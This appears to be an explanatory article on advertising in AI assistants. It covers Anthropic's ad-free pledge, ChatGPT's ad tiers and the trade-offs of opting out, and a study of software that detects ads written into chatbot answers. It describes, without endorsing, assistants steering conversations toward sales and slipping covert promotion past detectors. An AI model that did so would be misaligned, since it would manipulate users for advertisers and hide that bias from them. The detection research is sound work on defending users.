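Anthropic announced in *Claude is a space to think* in February 2026 that its assistant would remain free of ads. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers and product placements users did not ask for.

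Anthropic's main example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with ads would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. Anthropic argues that even a separate ad box gives a company a reason to maximise the time people spend, though the most useful conversation may be short. It also argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once they become part of revenue targets. Google's emails from 2019 support that last point.

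Nothing since then suggests that Anthropic has changed course. It filed to go public on 26 October, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad tier or sponsored answers among its sources of income. All $16.3 billion of its revenue in the first half of the year came from subscriptions and metered use of its models.

The promise is no more binding than OpenAI's. Anthropic says it will be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the decision, which leaves it free to change course. It also has at least $269 billion in computing commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the filing, compared with $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* says that these commitments and the share sale could test Anthropic's position, while advertisers grow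 more interested in its audience.

Still, Anthropic has much less reason to break its promise, because most of its money comes from paying customers. Ads shown to its smaller free audience would add little revenue and could put off the businesses that pay for the product. But its business model has bad incentives too. Anthropic gains when people use Claude more, because customers who pay by the token pay more for longer answers and subscribers who rarely use it are likely to cancel.

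Rivals already restrain OpenAI in some ways. It postponed its ads when Google's Gemini app was catching up, and it has since given free users more messages. Perplexity dropped advertising. This kind of pressure discourages changes that users can see, such as a crowded screen or a tight message limit, but does little about those they can't.

For people who don't pay, this pressure depends heavily on Gemini, the large free assistant that still has no ads. If Google adds ads to it, these users will mostly be choosing between services with ads and services with tight limits.

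### Paying to avoid ads

Among ChatGPT's paying subscribers, only those on Go see ads. People on the free plan can refuse ads, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation and deep research. In TechRadar's *I chose ChatGPT's ad-free option so you don't have to*, a reporter tries to find out how much this limits normal use and complains that OpenAI is evasive about the details.

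Go subscribers can't use the free option, so to avoid ads they have to upgrade to Plus or stop paying and accept the lower limits.

In August, OpenAI removed the text message limit for free users who accept ads. Unless it relaxed the ad-free version equally, free users now give up more by refusing ads. A person who reaches the ad-free limit may see a banner with a button to turn ads back on, just when they want to send another message.

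ChatGPT shows no ads in Temporary Chats, which don't use its memory. Turning off personalisation leaves the ads in place but limits the system to the current conversation when choosing them.

OpenAI could charge far less than it does for an ad-free plan. At the holiday peak, advertising earned about $2.50 per weekly user per year, or 21 cents a month. Even if a Go subscriber brought in five times that, an extra dollar or so a month would make up for the lost ad revenue. But OpenAI has good commercial reasons not to offer this. The ads on Go give people a reason to pay for Plus, and the users most willing to pay a dollar are probably those advertisers most want to reach.

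For the same reason, paid plans shift advertising onto people with less money more than they reduce it. Friedler and colleagues discuss an audit in which simulated lower-income accounts were more likely to see ads. This is consistent with such a shift, although all the accounts were on plans that carry ads. Plans without ads also give everyone some protection, because OpenAI has to keep its subscribers' trust. If subscribers use the same model as free users, a biased answer would put subscription income at risk too, and that income is larger than advertising income. The protection would weaken if free users got a different model, and they already get a smaller one by default.

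### Detecting ads in the text

Conventional ad blockers recognise ads by the web addresses they come from or the way a page loads them. An ad written into an answer arrives as ordinary text, so a blocker would have to spot it from the wording. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tests how well software can do this when advertisers try to avoid detection.

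The researchers started from a public collection of real answers by Brave Search, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat, mostly to commercial questions. Language models had inserted ads for real products into some of the answers. They trained seven detectors on this collection, then had older and newer models write more ads in four styles, which were either overt or covert and appealed to either emotion or reason. An overt, emotional ad might promise that Alder's dehumidifier will finally bring peace of mind to your home. A covert, rational one might list Alder among the options and mention that it uses little electricity.

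The table gives the share of ads that five of the detectors found, out of 1,904 in each test:

| Detector | What it examines | Ads like those in its training | Overt, emotional ads from newer models | Covert, rational ads from newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Each token, in the context of the whole answer | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| BERT | Each token, in context | 98.3% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
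| MPNet | Pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 94.9% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | The words in one sentence | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |
| Support-vector machine | The average meaning of one sentence's words | 81.2% | 72.4% | 50.8% |

The change of style barely affected the best detector, which missed 22 ads in its worst test, compared with 3 in the original one. Heineking and colleagues also tested simple detectors because many phones may not be able to run the better ones. The two simplest, which could run on almost any phone, missed about half of the covert ads. The support-vector machine also raised false alarms on about 40% of the answers without ads, which would make it useless as a blocker.

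Even ModernBERT's warnings would be less reliable if ads were rare. It wrongly flagged about ten of the 4,316 clean test answers, or 0.23%, but nearly a third of the test answers contained ads, so few of its warnings were wrong. If only one real answer in a hundred contained an ad, then among 10,000 answers the detector would find about 99 of the 100 ads and wrongly flag about 23 clean answers. At one in a thousand, it would find about ten ads and still wrongly flag about 23 clean answers, so most of its warnings would be wrong.

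A blocker also has to remove the ad without damaging the rest of the answer. ModernBERT was weaker at this. In covert, rational ads from newer models, it correctly marked only 69% of the time exactly where the product name, advertiser or other advertising text began and ended.

All the ads in the study were added to finished answers, and each promoted a named product with listed qualities. Heineking and colleagues have not yet tested text from a model that favours an advertiser throughout its answer, which would make the advertising harder to separate from the rest. Detectors also identify sales language, not whether an advertiser paid for it. A sentence recommending Alder's machine as the best one for a cold cellar may be the same whether or not Alder paid for it.

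These detectors may be more useful to auditors than to individual users. An auditor could compare how often a detector flags answers for accounts with and without ads. False alarms should be about equally common in both groups, so a clear difference would be evidence of promotional writing even if nobody could tell which answers contained it.
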